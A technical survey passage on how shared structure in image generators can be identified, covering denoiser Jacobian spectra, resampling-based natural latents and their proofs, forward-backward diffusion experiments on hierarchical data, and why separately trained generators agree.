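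The two-iris example shows the effect. There, the irises vary together with variance 200 and in opposite directions with variance 2. The ideal denoiser then gives:

| Noise variance | g for both irises together | g for one iris against the other | Correlation between the irises, given the noisy picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.005 |

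At the highest noise level, both values of g are almost zero. At the middle level, the gap between them is wide, and the effective rank is one for any threshold between 0.09 and 0.91. The gap is widest where the noise variance equals the geometric mean of the two variances, √(200 × 2) = 20. At the lowest level, the gap has closed and the effective rank is two.

The last column shows why the noise level matters when looking for shared quantities. With heavy noise, neither iris's brightness is visible, and any evidence about one also changes the denoiser's estimate of the other. With almost no noise, both are visible, and the uncertainty that remains is separate for each iris. The irises in the finished portrait are equally alike in all three cases, but a Jacobian taken at low noise would make them look unrelated.

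Ventura and colleagues describe three phases of generation that correspond to these rows. In the first, noise hides all structure and the spectrum is flat. In the second, gaps open between directions with different variances, and the model reproduces how the data are distributed along them. In the third, these intermediate gaps close, leaving only the gap between directions in which the data vary and those in which they don't.

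The researchers tested the theory on a network trained on artificial data. Each example had 100 numbers, but the data varied along only 40 directions, thirty with a variance of 1 and ten with a variance of 0.01. The gaps opened in the predicted order, with the high-variance directions separating first. When they drew many different variances between 0.01 and 1, the steps merged into a smooth curve.

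Models trained on real images mostly gave smooth curves too. The researchers saw traces of intermediate gaps for MNIST digits, CelebA faces and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where the gaps were hardest to see. Only the final gap was clear. For MNIST, it indicated about 100 dimensions, which agrees with an earlier estimate by another group. This number includes all the ways a digit can vary, even those that affect only one part of it.

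It would be better to cut off the singular values of a region's Jacobian at a gap in the spectrum than at a rank chosen because it gives good edits. But the number of directions above the gap would apply to only one noise level, so one would have to repeat the comparison at several. If a region's spectrum is smooth, as these results suggest it often will be, the region has no natural number of shared directions.

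### Transformers and flow matching

The U-Net experiments don't show whether newer generators behave the same way. Many replace the U-Net with a transformer, which has no single narrowest layer to serve as h-space. Transformers still have a Jacobian with respect to the noisy image, and the ones Chen and colleagues tested had the same U-shaped rank as the U-Net.

Other models use flow matching, which trains a network to predict a velocity, the direction in which the noisy picture should move at each moment. Chen and colleagues also plotted rank and linearity for a flow-matching model, but left editing directly in the latent spaces of such models to future work.

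*Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), which introduces a way to remove concepts such as nudity from flow-matching generators, relies on a stronger claim, that the Jacobian of the velocity has low rank and that the difference between "nudity" and "dressed" lies within its range. It cites work on diffusion editing as evidence for the low rank. But when the Jacobian J of the clean-image estimate x̂₀ has low rank, the velocity's Jacobian has high rank. If the noisy picture is the mixture xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, the predicted velocity is (xₜ − x̂₀)/t and its Jacobian is (I − J)/t, which multiplies every direction that J maps to zero by 1/t. Chen and colleagues make the same point about networks that predict noise. To compare regions in a flow-matching model, one should therefore first convert the velocity v into an estimate of the clean image, x̂₀ = xₜ − tv, and differentiate that.

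## How can resampling find shared information without derivatives?

Resampling works on the image rather than the generator's input. A model redraws one part of the image given the other parts. If something specific to the original reappears, the other parts must also have contained information about it. The method requires a model that can redraw the part, but no latent vector or linear approximation.

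Wentworth and Lorell turned this idea into a general procedure in June 2024. They proved that for a system of at least three parts, the procedure gives a variable not much worse than the best natural latent. They tested it on a normal distribution, not on images.

### Redrawing every part once

*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* starts from the joint distribution of the parts X₁, …, Xₙ. Let X₋ᵢ stand for all the original parts except Xᵢ. For each i, one draws a new part X′ᵢ from the distribution of Xᵢ given X₋ᵢ. The new parts together form X′, so

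P[X′ = x′ | X = x] = ∏ᵢ P[Xᵢ = x′ᵢ | X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ].

Every draw uses the original parts, not redrawn ones. Redrawing from redrawn parts would add a little error each round, and over many rounds these errors would erase any quantity that the parts carry only approximately.

The post's example is a biased die rolled 1,500 times, in three batches of 500. To redraw the first batch, one samples a bias that fits the 1,000 rolls in the other two, then makes 500 new rolls with that bias. If those 1,000 rolls contain 245 sixes, the sampled chance of a six will be close to 24.5 per cent, and the new batch will typically contain between 110 and 135 sixes. A fair die would average 83, so the new batch still shows that the die favours sixes. But the order of the rolls in the original first batch is lost, because the other two batches contain no information about it. The same happens when one redraws the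 second and third batches, each with its own newly sampled bias.

The match is only approximate. If the second batch contains unusually many sixes by chance, the estimate of the bias goes up, and so does the expected number of sixes in the new first batch. X′ therefore depends slightly on chance variation in the second batch, which cannot be inferred from the original first batch alone.

X′ is an unusual summary, since it consists of 1,500 new rolls. It can still be a natural latent because what counts is its information about the original data, and the fresh randomness has no connection with that data. This requires a looser version of strong redundancy than the one given earlier, which limited all the uncertainty that remains about Λ after one has seen a single part. Here the error is

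ε_red = I(Λ; X₋ᵢ | Xᵢ),

the information about Λ that the other parts would add once one has seen part i. Fresh noise in Λ does not increase this number. The mediation error, ε_med, measures how far the parts are from independent given Λ. Both errors are in bits, and both are zero for an exact natural latent.

### For the redrawn parts, redundancy implies mediation

Normally one has to check mediation and redundancy separately. The post's first theorem shows that for X′, a small redundancy error guarantees a small mediation error. For every part i,

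I(Xᵢ; X₋ᵢ | X′) ≤ I(X′; X₋ᵢ | Xᵢ).

The proof depends on one fact about the construction. Since X′ᵢ comes from the same conditional distribution as Xᵢ, it has the same statistical relationship to the other parts. Knowing X′ᵢ therefore leaves exactly as much uncertainty about X₋ᵢ as knowing Xᵢ does, or H(X₋ᵢ | Xᵢ) = H(X₋ᵢ | X′ᵢ). Hence

I(X′; X₋ᵢ | Xᵢ) = H(X₋ᵢ | Xᵢ) − H(X₋ᵢ | Xᵢ, X′)
= H(X₋ᵢ | X′ᵢ) − H(X₋ᵢ | Xᵢ, X′)
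≥ H(X₋ᵢ | X′) − H(X₋ᵢ | Xᵢ, X′)
= I(Xᵢ; X₋ᵢ | X′).

The inequality holds because X′ includes X′ᵢ, and additional information cannot increase the uncertainty on average.

### If a good natural latent exists, the redrawn parts are nearly as good

The second theorem compares X′ with every other possible variable. If some Λ satisfies the two conditions with errors ε_med and ε_red, then the strong redundancy error of X′ is at most

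9ε_med + 7ε_red.

By the first theorem, this also limits the mediation error of X′. For three parts, the proof has four steps:

1. Any one part accounts for nearly all the dependence between the other two. X₁ reveals almost everything the data show about Λ, and Λ explains almost everything X₂ and X₃ have in common, so I(X₂; X₃ | X₁) is at most ε_med + ε_red. The same limit applies to X₂ and X′₃, because X′₃ is related to X₁ and X₂ exactly as X₃ is.
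2. No single part is indispensable for predicting X′. For example, X₂ influences only X′₁ and X′₃. X₃ can stand in for it in predicting X′₁, and X₁ can do so in predicting X′₃.
3. Λ contains nearly everything that X reveals about X′. By step 2, any two parts suffice to predict X′, and the third is almost independent of them given Λ. Applying this to each part in turn shows that none of them adds much once one knows Λ.
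4. Any one part reveals Λ almost as well as all of them do, so it also reveals almost everything X shows about X′. This is strong redundancy for X′.

Wentworth and Lorell thought the numbers 9 and 7 were unattractively large and invited readers to improve them. For three parts, both can be reduced to 5. Let ε be the largest of the dependences in step 1. Standard entropy inequalities show that, once X₁ is known, X₂ and X₃ together add at most ε of information about X′₂, at most ε about X′₃ and at most 3ε about X′₁. The three redraws are independent given X, so the total is at most 5ε.

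The theorem makes a failed search informative, unlike the failure of the image editor. If we calculate X′ and find that its redundancy error is large, then no variable satisfies both conditions well for those parts. A different choice of parts might still have a natural latent.

The proof needs at least three parts because step 1 uses one part to separate two others. Wentworth and Lorell expected the result to hold for two parts, but had not proved it. The proof therefore does not cover eye colour in portraits, which appears in only two irises. Cutting each iris in half would give four parts, but the two halves of one iris also share details that cross the cut and do not appear in the other eye. Strong redundancy would then fail, even if eye colour were a perfect natural latent over the two whole irises. Light direction would be easier to test, because it affects the forehead, both cheeks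 and the chin.

### A check with 24 noisy measurements

Wentworth and Lorell tested the construction on a system with a known shared variable. The variable θ has a standard normal distribution, and each of 24 parts is a noisy measurement of it, Xᵢ = θ + αZᵢ, with independent standard normal noise Zᵢ and α = 0.5. They calculated X′ from the distribution of the measurements alone and compared it with θ:

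| Error, in bits | θ | X′ |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0 (to numerical precision) | 0.001 |
| Strong redundancy, for one randomly chosen part | 2.139 | 2.131 |
| Weak redundancy | 0.0304 | 0.0301 |

X′ was therefore about as good as θ on every condition, although the calculation did not use θ. The strong redundancy error was far below the theorem's upper bound of 7 × 2.139, or about 15 bits.

However, θ is not a good strong natural latent in this system. All 24 measurements together give 3.30 bits about θ, while a single one gives only 1.16. The 2.14-bit difference is the strong redundancy error, ½ log₂(97/5), where 1/5 is the variance of θ after one measurement and 1/97 is its variance after all 24. Weak redundancy holds much better, because leaving out one of the 24 measurements loses only 0.03 bits. Grouping the measurements into three batches of eight reduces the strong error to 0.78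 bits.

More precise measurements would not reduce the error, which rises towards ½ log₂ 24, or 2.29 bits, as α approaches zero. The post's description of θ as strongly redundant when α is small is true only relative to the total information, which grows without limit. The average of 24 measurements is always more precise than any one of them, and for a continuous quantity each gain in precision counts as information. One therefore has to decide what precision matters, as with the principal angles and mutual information of two image regions.

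From the error of 2.13 bits, the post concludes that this system has no natural latent with 9ε_med + 7ε_red below 2.13. Even with perfect mediation, this excludes only variables with a redundancy error below 0.30 bits. Step 1 of the proof gives a stronger result without any redrawing. Given one measurement, a group of 12 others still shares 1.21 bits with the remaining 11, so ε_med + ε_red must be at least 1.21 for any variable.

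### The faulty proof of 2025 and its replacement

The fresh noise in X′ does not invalidate the theorems, but it is a problem in practice. Someone who wants to control eye colour needs the colour itself rather than a newly drawn portrait with the same colour. Wentworth and Lorell therefore also study deterministic natural latents, which *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* defines using the stricter form of redundancy given at the start. They conjectured that whenever a noisy natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with errors at most a constant factor larger.

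*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a proof published in August 2025, relied on a different kind of resampling, which redraws the latent variable and leaves the data unchanged. Given a variable Λ that X₁ and X₂ each reveal, the method samples a replacement Λ′ from the distribution of Λ given X₂. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* claimed that the replacement's redundancy error is at most nine times the original error.

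The claim was wrong. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found the mistake after about 20 hours of working through the proof, as they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). One step replaced the information measure with a squared distance, which is accurate only if the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1. The proof shrank both probabilities together, so their difference vanished but their ratio stayed the same. With Lorell's help, Harwood and Gillen then strengthened their counterexamples until the error grew by an unlimited factor.

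They still believed the conjecture. In numerical searches over pairs of two-valued variables, the best deterministic variable had at most about 1.82 times the total error of the best noisy one. For three-valued variables, the largest reliable ratios of these errors were around 1.79. In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof of the conjecture, which the proof-checking program Lean verified. The proof guarantees only a factor of 1,771, and contributors have since reported reducing this to 96.

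These corrections concern redrawing a latent variable. The mistake does not affect the 2024 theorem about redrawn data, which does not use the faulty approximation.

### What the test would require on images

Applying the construction to a generator requires a model that can redraw a region given the rest of the picture. A GAN does not do this directly, so one would have to search for many latent vectors that reproduce the fixed regions and sample among them with the right probabilities. Diffusion models are better suited to filling in missing regions.

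The model must also draw a random sample, not its best guess. Suppose a portrait's left eye is missing and the right iris is brown. A model that always fills in the average of all plausible left eyes would get the colour right but blur the lashes. The replacement would lack the independent variation that the construction relies on, so the first theorem would not apply.

The choice of which pixels to keep also matters. If one redraws the left eye while keeping every pixel around it, details that cross the border will survive. Neighbouring regions cause the same problem in the Jacobian test. One could avoid it by choosing a few well-separated patches and redrawing each from the others alone, with the rest of the portrait hidden. The model would then have to fill in an almost empty picture, which is harder than repairing a small hole.

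Even a small patch has too many pixel values to estimate conditional mutual information directly from a reasonable number of pictures. It is easier to measure one feature, such as the average colour of the iris. If this colour has a variance of 1 across portraits but only 0.05 across repeated redraws of the same portrait, and both distributions are normal, the fixed regions carry ½ log₂ 20, or about 2.2, bits of information about the colour. This shows that the regions share information about colour, but not that colour explains everything they share or that each region alone reveals it.

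Reducing every patch to its average colour can also give misleading results. If a patch's full pixel pattern reveals the direction of the light but its average colour doesn't, two other patches may still look dependent given only that average. This dependence would come from the discarded detail, so the measured errors could be too high.

Even a good image model only approximates the distribution of real pictures. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* suggests that the guarantee that two observers' natural latents match may fail when their predictions differ slightly. A variable that passes the test in a generator may therefore not be a natural latent of the photographs, even if the generator's pictures look realistic.

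### Checking a candidate instead

In the discussion of *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, a reader asked how one might find the natural latents in Llama, a large language model. The author replied that people will more often find a candidate by some other method and then check whether it satisfies the conditions. He said resampling is mainly useful for ruling out anything better, for example when designing a toy environment with known natural latents in which to train a network. Until fairly recently, he had thought of resampling as the main way to find natural latents.

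For an image generator, a candidate for the shared information could be one of the shared directions from the region Jacobians, or a measured feature such as iris colour. One would then test whether the candidate can be inferred from each region alone, and whether the regions are independent once it is fixed. Another reader asked whether such tests would rely on samples or on analysis of the model's internal structure, and was told that this is a big open question.

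*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* suggests finding candidates by looking for a variable Λ that maximises the sum of its mutual information with each part, Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; Λ), while keeping its own entropy H(Λ) low. One bit of eye colour that both irises reveal adds two bits to the sum and one bit to the entropy. One bit about a single lash adds the same entropy but only one bit to the sum. The post argues that this approach is probably computationally easier than optimising mediation and redundancy directly.

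Wentworth and Lorell also proposed a test that needs no separate candidate latent. The test is to look in a dataset for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Any one of them is then a natural latent over the other two, although it may contain noise. With images, one could choose three distant regions and check whether each pair is independent given the third. Regions that share nothing also pass, so one must first confirm that they are dependent.

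### Is resampling necessary if a model covers many scenes?

A reader questioned the need for an earlier version of Wentworth's resampling idea, which treated the world as one fixed network of variables. The reader preferred to think of a succession of scenes, each with its own network, connected by regularities such as the laws of physics or the resemblance between chairs in different rooms. One could then define abstractions as the ingredients of a good generative model and judge the model by how well it predicts the next scene. The reader also pointed out that some useful ingredients, such as "it is nighttime", have no particular location.

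Wentworth replied that he was working on the inverse problem, which was to calculate the abstractions of a given model. He expected a clean solution to make it easier to work out which models fit a given set of abstractions.

One can judge an image generator without resampling if its purpose is only to predict or produce pictures. But one cannot tell from good pictures which quantities connect distant regions. Resampling, or a check of the same conditions, is useful for finding those quantities. It also works for nighttime, since every region of an outdoor picture can show whether it is dark.

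However, testing on a mixture of scenes can hide a failure. Suppose one per cent of a generator's pictures are night scenes, and a proposed variable accounts for what distant regions share by day but not by night. The night scenes contribute so little to the average error that the variable may still pass. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* proves that if a variable remains an approximate natural latent when the mixture's proportions change, it is also one within each component. One could therefore repeat the test with more night scenes, or with each kind of scene separately.

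## What changes together when a diffusion model partly redraws an image?

When a diffusion model partly redraws a photograph, blocks of the picture change together. The blocks are largest when the redraw starts about 60 to 70 per cent of the way through the noising steps, which is also where the subject of the photograph tends to change. Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues measured these blocks in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) and explained them with a model in which a tree of hidden symbols generates the data.

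### Adding noise and removing it again

Their procedure, called a forward-backward experiment, has three steps:

1. Add noise to a picture x₀ up to step t of the T noising steps. The researchers call t the inversion time.
2. Denoise the result to get a new picture x̂₀, with some fresh randomness at each step.
3. Compare the two pictures part by part, and record which parts changed.

The procedure is random, so repeating it from the same starting picture gives different redraws. With an ideal denoiser, each redraw is a random draw from the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy picture. Unlike in the natural-latent construction, no part of the picture stays intact, because the noise partly hides every part.

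Adding a little noise before redrawing an image changes only fine details, while adding more can turn a picture of one kind of object into a picture of another. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) reports averages over 100,000 samples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some low-level features of the original image survived even after its class (the kind of object shown) had changed. The paper did not examine how the changes were arranged across the picture.

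### A tree of hidden symbols

Sclocchi and colleagues derive their prediction from the Random Hierarchy Model, which generates strings of symbols instead of pictures. Each string starts from a single symbol, the root, which represents the class. The root produces s symbols, each of these produces another s, and so on for L levels. Only the symbols at the bottom level are visible.

In the main simulation, s = 2 and L = 9, so each string has 2⁹ = 512 visible symbols. Every level has a vocabulary of 32 symbols, and each symbol can produce any of eight pairs, chosen at random and then kept fixed. No two symbols can produce the same pair, so one can work out the whole tree from the visible string. Denoising is possible because only 256 of the 1,024 possible pairs ever occur, so the surrounding symbols limit what a missing symbol can be.

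The tree explains why changes come in blocks. If a redraw replaces a hidden symbol three levels above the bottom, it must regenerate all eight visible symbols below that hidden symbol, and most of them will probably change. Replacing the root affects all 512 visible symbols.

How far up the tree the changes reach depends on the noise. Let p₀ be the average probability that the noisy evidence gives to the original value of a visible symbol, and pₗ the corresponding probability for a hidden symbol l levels up, based on everything below it. For s = 2, with v symbols and m pairs per symbol, averaging over the possible rules gives

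pₗ₊₁ = [pₗ² + a(1 − pₗ²)] / [pₗ² + b(1 − pₗ²)],

where a = (m − 1)/(v² − 1) and b = (mv − 1)/(v² − 1). With v = 32 and m = 8, the probabilities develop as follows:

| Visible symbols | 3 levels up | 6 levels up | 9 levels up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Above the threshold, p* ≈ 0.29, the evidence adds up until the original root is certain. Below it, the evidence fades until the original root is no more likely than any of the other 31 symbols.

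In the first row, the higher symbols are nearly certain, so only the lower ones vary between redraws and the blocks are small. In the last row, the higher symbols change in almost every redraw. The visible symbols then usually change too, but knowing whether one changed gives little information about whether a distant one did. Near the threshold, symbols high up the tree change in some redraws and not in others, and large blocks change or stay the same with them.

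Each level multiplies a small difference from p* by the slope F′ of the formula at p*, which is about 1.44 here. The closer the noise level ε is to its critical value ε*, the more levels it takes for the probability to move away from p*. Since each level doubles the length of the block, the correlation length ξ, the typical distance over which changes are linked, grows as

ξ ∼ |ε − ε*|^(−ν), with ν = log s / log F′.

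This formula gives ν ≈ 1.9 for these settings, while Sclocchi and colleagues report 1.78. With either value, halving the distance to the critical noise level makes the blocks three to four times as long. Their length would grow without limit in an infinitely deep tree, but it peaks in a finite one. The simulation used 256 starting strings and 256 redraws of each, and its results agreed closely with the theory. The peak was at ε ≈ 0.74, where the original root also stops being recoverable.

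### Measuring joint changes

To measure the blocks, the researchers assign each visible symbol i a number σᵢ, which is +1 if the symbol changed in a given redraw and −1 if it did not. The correlation function for symbols i and j is

Cᵢⱼ = ⟨σᵢσⱼ⟩ − ⟨σᵢ⟩⟨σⱼ⟩,

where the angle brackets denote an average over redraws of the same starting string. The researchers then average Cᵢⱼ over starting strings. It is positive if the two symbols tend to change in the same redraws, and zero if their changes are unrelated, even if both change often.

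The susceptibility combines all the pairs into one number:

χ = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Cᵢᵢ.

If the string consists of independent blocks of b symbols, and the symbols in each block always change together, then the susceptibility χ equals b. It therefore estimates how many symbols change together, while the correlation length measures how far apart they can be.

### The experiment on photographs

For photographs, Sclocchi and colleagues used a publicly available diffusion model trained on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. They chose a version that does not take the class as an input, because a model given the class could not switch to a different one. They tested a range of inversion times, and at each one they made 128 redraws of each of 344 images from ImageNet's validation set, about 44,000 redraws in all per inversion time.

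The comparison uses CLIP instead of raw pixels. CLIP crops each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, divides it into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, and represents each patch with 768 numbers from CLIP's last layer. σᵢ is now the distance between a patch's 768 numbers before and after the redraw, instead of +1 or −1.

The susceptibility, χ, peaked at an inversion time of 0.6T to 0.7T, where the correlation between patches declined gradually with distance and extended across the whole picture. The correlation fell off faster at lower and higher noise. The researchers plot the peak's height but do not state it in the text. By definition, χ would be 1 if the patches changed independently and 49 if their changes were all perfectly correlated.

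To find out when the class changed, they ran an image classifier on 10,000 pictures and their redraws and compared the outputs. The similarity dropped sharply at about 0.6T, close to the peak in susceptibility, as the tree model predicts. A similar experiment on Wikipedia text used a model that masks words instead of adding noise. The correlation length peaked at seven to eight tokens (words or pieces of words) at a masking level of about 60 per cent.

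Using CLIP complicates the result for photographs, because CLIP mixes information from all the patches before it produces the final numbers for each one. If only the dog in a picture changes, the numbers for a patch of grass may change too. This mixing alone would not obviously produce a peak at one noise level, but it could make the blocks look larger than they are. Repeating the measurement with features computed from each patch separately would help rule out this error.

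The grid is also small, so the distances between its patches vary by less than a factor of ten. This makes it hard to distinguish the power law the theory predicts from other gradual declines.

### Does the peak require a hierarchy?

Any picture with smooth regions has correlated pixels, so correlated changes might not require hidden symbols. Sclocchi and colleagues tested this on random Gaussian fields, which have correlations over long distances but no tree. The blocks of change grew steadily with the noise, peaking only at t = T. In such a field, noise erases fine patterns first and broad ones last. The correlation also rose with the noise in the two-iris example, which is Gaussian too.

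This result rules out one simple alternative, but a peak can also occur without a tree. Suppose each photograph belongs to one of 1,000 classes, and each patch depends on the class and on independent details. At low noise the class never changes, and at high noise it changes in almost every redraw. In both cases, the variation between redraws comes almost entirely from the independent details. At intermediate noise the class changes in only some redraws, and all 49 patches change with it. The susceptibility peaks at the class transition, even though there is only one hidden variable.

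Blocks of intermediate size that grow as the noise approaches the transition are better evidence of a hierarchy. The example pictures show growing groups of changed patches, and some of these groups correspond to new objects. But neighbouring patches resemble each other in most photographs, so part of this growth may have the same cause as in the Gaussian fields.

In *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models*, Ambrogioni (2026) explains the sudden appearance of large structures without assuming a hierarchy. The explanation relies on symmetries in the data and on networks that process every location in the same way, using only a limited neighbourhood around it. In such a network, broad, slowly varying patterns become unstable at a critical noise level, and small random differences then grow into large regions.

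Ambrogioni tested this on a model made of 5 by 5 patches, most of them entirely bright or entirely dark, and on networks trained on pictures of clothing and on ImageNet. In all of them, a correlation length estimated from the Jacobian of the denoising process peaked around when large structures began to form. In the ImageNet model, a brief push towards a chosen class also worked better at this noise level than at a random noise level for almost all ten classes tested.

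These experiments follow a picture as it emerges from noise. They do not measure which parts change between an original and its redraws, so they do not contradict the measurements of Sclocchi and colleagues, but they do make a peak weaker evidence of a hierarchy. The theory assumes approximate symmetries, and Ambrogioni notes that instabilities may have a different structure in models such as Stable Diffusion, which generate a compressed version of the picture.

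### What redraws add to a derivative

A redraw can replace a dog with a different animal, which a small step in a direction found from a Jacobian cannot do. An ideal denoiser's Jacobian gives the covariances between pixels, but even these can miss some connections. Suppose that in some redraws the fur on a dog's head and tail changes from smooth to curly. If the curls fall in unrelated places, the pixels in the two regions may be uncorrelated, even though the regions always change together. Each redraw is a complete picture, so one can compare any of its features, such as the texture of the fur.

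For a single photograph, the correlation function shows which distant patches change together. With 128 redraws, two unrelated patches would typically have a correlation of about 0.09 by chance, positive or negative, so a strong correlation would be easy to distinguish from chance. The main results of Sclocchi and colleagues are averages over many photographs and over all pairs of patches the same distance apart, so they give a length scale but don't identify which parts are linked.

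The experiment also doesn't show what the patches share, or how many quantities they share. One shared quantity could give the same susceptibility as ten. Because σᵢ measures only how far a patch's numbers moved, two eyes that both turn blue can give the same result as one that turns blue and one that turns green. The experiment cannot test mediation because it doesn't identify a quantity to hold fixed.

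### Repeating the redraw

In *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps*, Kang, Levi and colleagues (2026) repeatedly redraw a picture, starting each time from the previous result. With an exact diffusion model, this process does not change the overall distribution of pictures, so one can see which features of the original survive longest. Levi and Wyart also worked on the earlier experiments, so this is not an independent check.

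The researchers started from 20 ImageNet photographs and made chains of 100 redraws at several noise levels. They compared each redrawn image with its original using the layers of an image classifier. The early layers respond mostly to simple features such as edges, and the deep layers to more abstract ones.

When each redraw used 10 per cent of the noising steps, the early features changed much faster than the deep ones. At 40 per cent the difference was smaller, and at 80 per cent the deep features changed slightly faster. The tree model predicts both orders. A change in one symbol doesn't always alter the symbol above it, so some changes never reach the higher levels. But those levels have fewer symbols, so each change that does reach them affects a larger share. Larger redraws cause more changes to reach them.

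The persistence of deep features at low noise is weak evidence about the photographs, because a classifier trained to recognise objects also learns to ignore small changes. That learned tolerance is less likely to explain why the order reverses at high noise, but the reversal was slight and the sample was small.

The tree model suggests another reason why a feature may persist. If only a small fraction of the possible symbol groups can occur, changing one visible symbol at a time cannot turn a string into most of the other valid strings, so the chain stays near its starting point however long it runs. A feature of a photograph could similarly survive many small redraws because no series of small, plausible changes leads to a picture without it. Kang and colleagues found that larger redraws let the chain move away from its starting point in the tree model. They caution that real diffusion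 models make small errors that can build up over a long chain, and that their tree is simpler than real data because it has the same number of branches everywhere and equally likely rules.

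## Does agreement between separately trained generators show that the structure comes from the images?

Agreement between separately trained generators shows that a structure doesn't depend on one training run or one set of photographs. It doesn't show that the structure comes from the images, because networks of similar design can share tendencies that don't come from their training data. Even a structure that does come from the images may be only a correlation between pixels.

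The argument from agreement is that the chance effects of training should differ between two networks that start from different random weights and learn from different portraits of the same kind. If small input changes can still alter a given portrait in the same ways in both networks, as they roughly did in Wentworth's two MNIST generators, the common cause is probably the portraits.

However, the two networks usually also have the same architecture, training objective and optimisation method. These favour some solutions over others before the network is trained on any images, an effect called inductive bias.

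### Denoisers trained on different photographs

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of U-Net denoisers on non-overlapping sets of CelebA portraits. They removed duplicates, reduced the portraits to 80 by 80 pixels, and varied the size of the sets from one picture to 100,000. They then started both denoisers in each pair from the same noise and compared the resulting portraits.

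With up to 100 training pictures, each network reproduced pictures from its own set. With 1,000, it produced distorted versions of them. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical portraits that no longer resembled pictures in either set.

The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, the dot product of two pictures divided by the product of their lengths. As the training sets grew, the similarity between the two networks' portraits rose, while the similarity between each portrait and its closest training picture fell. Copying therefore cannot explain the agreement. But small features barely affect cosine similarity. If two portraits were unrelated in an eye region that contained one per cent of their squared pixel values, and matched everywhere else, their similarity would still be 0.99.

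*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) reports that the same agreement holds across architectures, training procedures and samplers, and for the denoisers themselves as well as the finished pictures.

Separately trained denoisers should agree to some extent because, for a given distribution of pictures and noise level, only one denoiser minimizes the average squared error. Two networks that come close to it must also be close to each other. GANs have no such unique solution, so two equally good GANs can turn the same latent vector into different faces. Surprisingly, 100,000 portraits are enough for the denoisers to agree. The agreement shows that they compute nearly the same function, but they could still represent faces differently internally.

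Kadkhodaie and colleagues also examined the Jacobian of a denoiser trained on 100,000 faces. Evaluated at a noisy portrait, the Jacobian's leading eigenvectors were wave-like patterns that ran along the outlines of the face and across its smooth areas. The waves became finer as the eigenvalues fell. They call these patterns a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis.

To find out whether such patterns come from the pictures or from the network, they trained a denoiser on 100,000 artificial pictures of disks that varied in only five ways: horizontal position, vertical position, size, brightness, and background brightness. At low noise, the best possible denoiser would therefore have five eigenvalues well above zero. The trained network's first five eigenvectors closely matched these five kinds of change. But it had further eigenvectors with substantial eigenvalues, which were waves along the edge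 of the disk and in the background. The number of these extra eigenvectors grew as the noise fell, and they made the denoiser perform worse than the best possible one.

These extra waves come from the network's inductive bias, since no disk in the training set varies this way. Two U-Nets trained on separate sets of disks would presumably agree on them too. Someone who counted the degrees of freedom that the two networks share would find more than five and might wrongly attribute them all to the disks.

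In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the pixels of every face in the same way. This loses no information, because the scrambling can be reversed exactly, but the network denoised scrambled faces much less well than normal ones. The U-Net's design evidently suits pictures in which neighbouring pixels are related.

### How much the mean and covariance predict

A different explanation accepts that the agreement comes from the images but attributes much of it to their simplest statistics. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, compare trained networks with the best denoiser that is restricted to a linear formula. If μ is the average training picture, C the covariance matrix of the pixels and σ² the noise variance, this denoiser, known as the Wiener filter, is

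D(x) = μ + C(C + σ²I)⁻¹(x − μ).

It would be the ideal denoiser if the pictures had a Gaussian distribution. Whatever the pictures show, it uses only their mean and covariance.

Applying it at every noise level gives an exact formula for the finished picture. If the initial noise is strong, the formula is approximately

x₀ ≈ μ + C^(1/2)n,

where n is the initial noise rescaled to have variance 1. As the Kempner Institute's *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models* explains, the amount of each feature in the picture depends on how far the noise happens to point along that feature, multiplied by an amplification factor.

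In the two-iris example, the irises' shared brightness has a variance of 200, so one unit of noise along this pattern moves the picture by √200, or about 14.1, and makes each iris 10 units brighter than average. An estimate of this variance from 30,000 portraits would typically be wrong by less than one per cent. Two linear generators, each fitted to a separate set of 30,000 portraits, would therefore brighten the irises by almost exactly the same amount, although neither generator contains anything that corresponds to an eye.

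The formula also gives a baseline for the region comparison. The Jacobian of the linear generator with respect to n is C^(1/2), so for two regions A and B,

J_A J_Bᵀ = C_AB,

which is simply the covariance between the two regions in the training photographs. One can calculate it without training a network. If a trained generator's shared directions match those of C_AB, the network has added nothing to what the pixel correlations already show.

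Wang and colleagues tested the idea on U-Nets and on diffusion transformers (DiTs), which divide a picture into patches and let every patch use information from every other. They took two separate sets of 30,000 portraits, at 32 by 32 pixels, and trained one network of each kind on each set. All four networks produced similar faces from the same noise. The linear formula gave nearly identical faces for the two sets, and these resembled the networks' faces.

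To make the statistics of the training sets differ, the researchers then ranked portraits by the second principal component, the pattern with the second-largest variance. They trained separate networks on 3,000 portraits from the top of the ranking, 3,000 from the middle and 3,000 from the bottom. With both architectures, these networks agreed less with one another than networks trained on two random sets did, and those trained on the top and bottom agreed least. This result supports the linear explanation, but the ranking may also separate portraits by pose or lighting, which would change far more than the mean and covariance.

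Changes during training give further support. Over 250,000 training steps, the U-Nets' pictures first moved closer to the linear prediction and later moved away from it. As they moved away, networks trained on different sets also agreed less.

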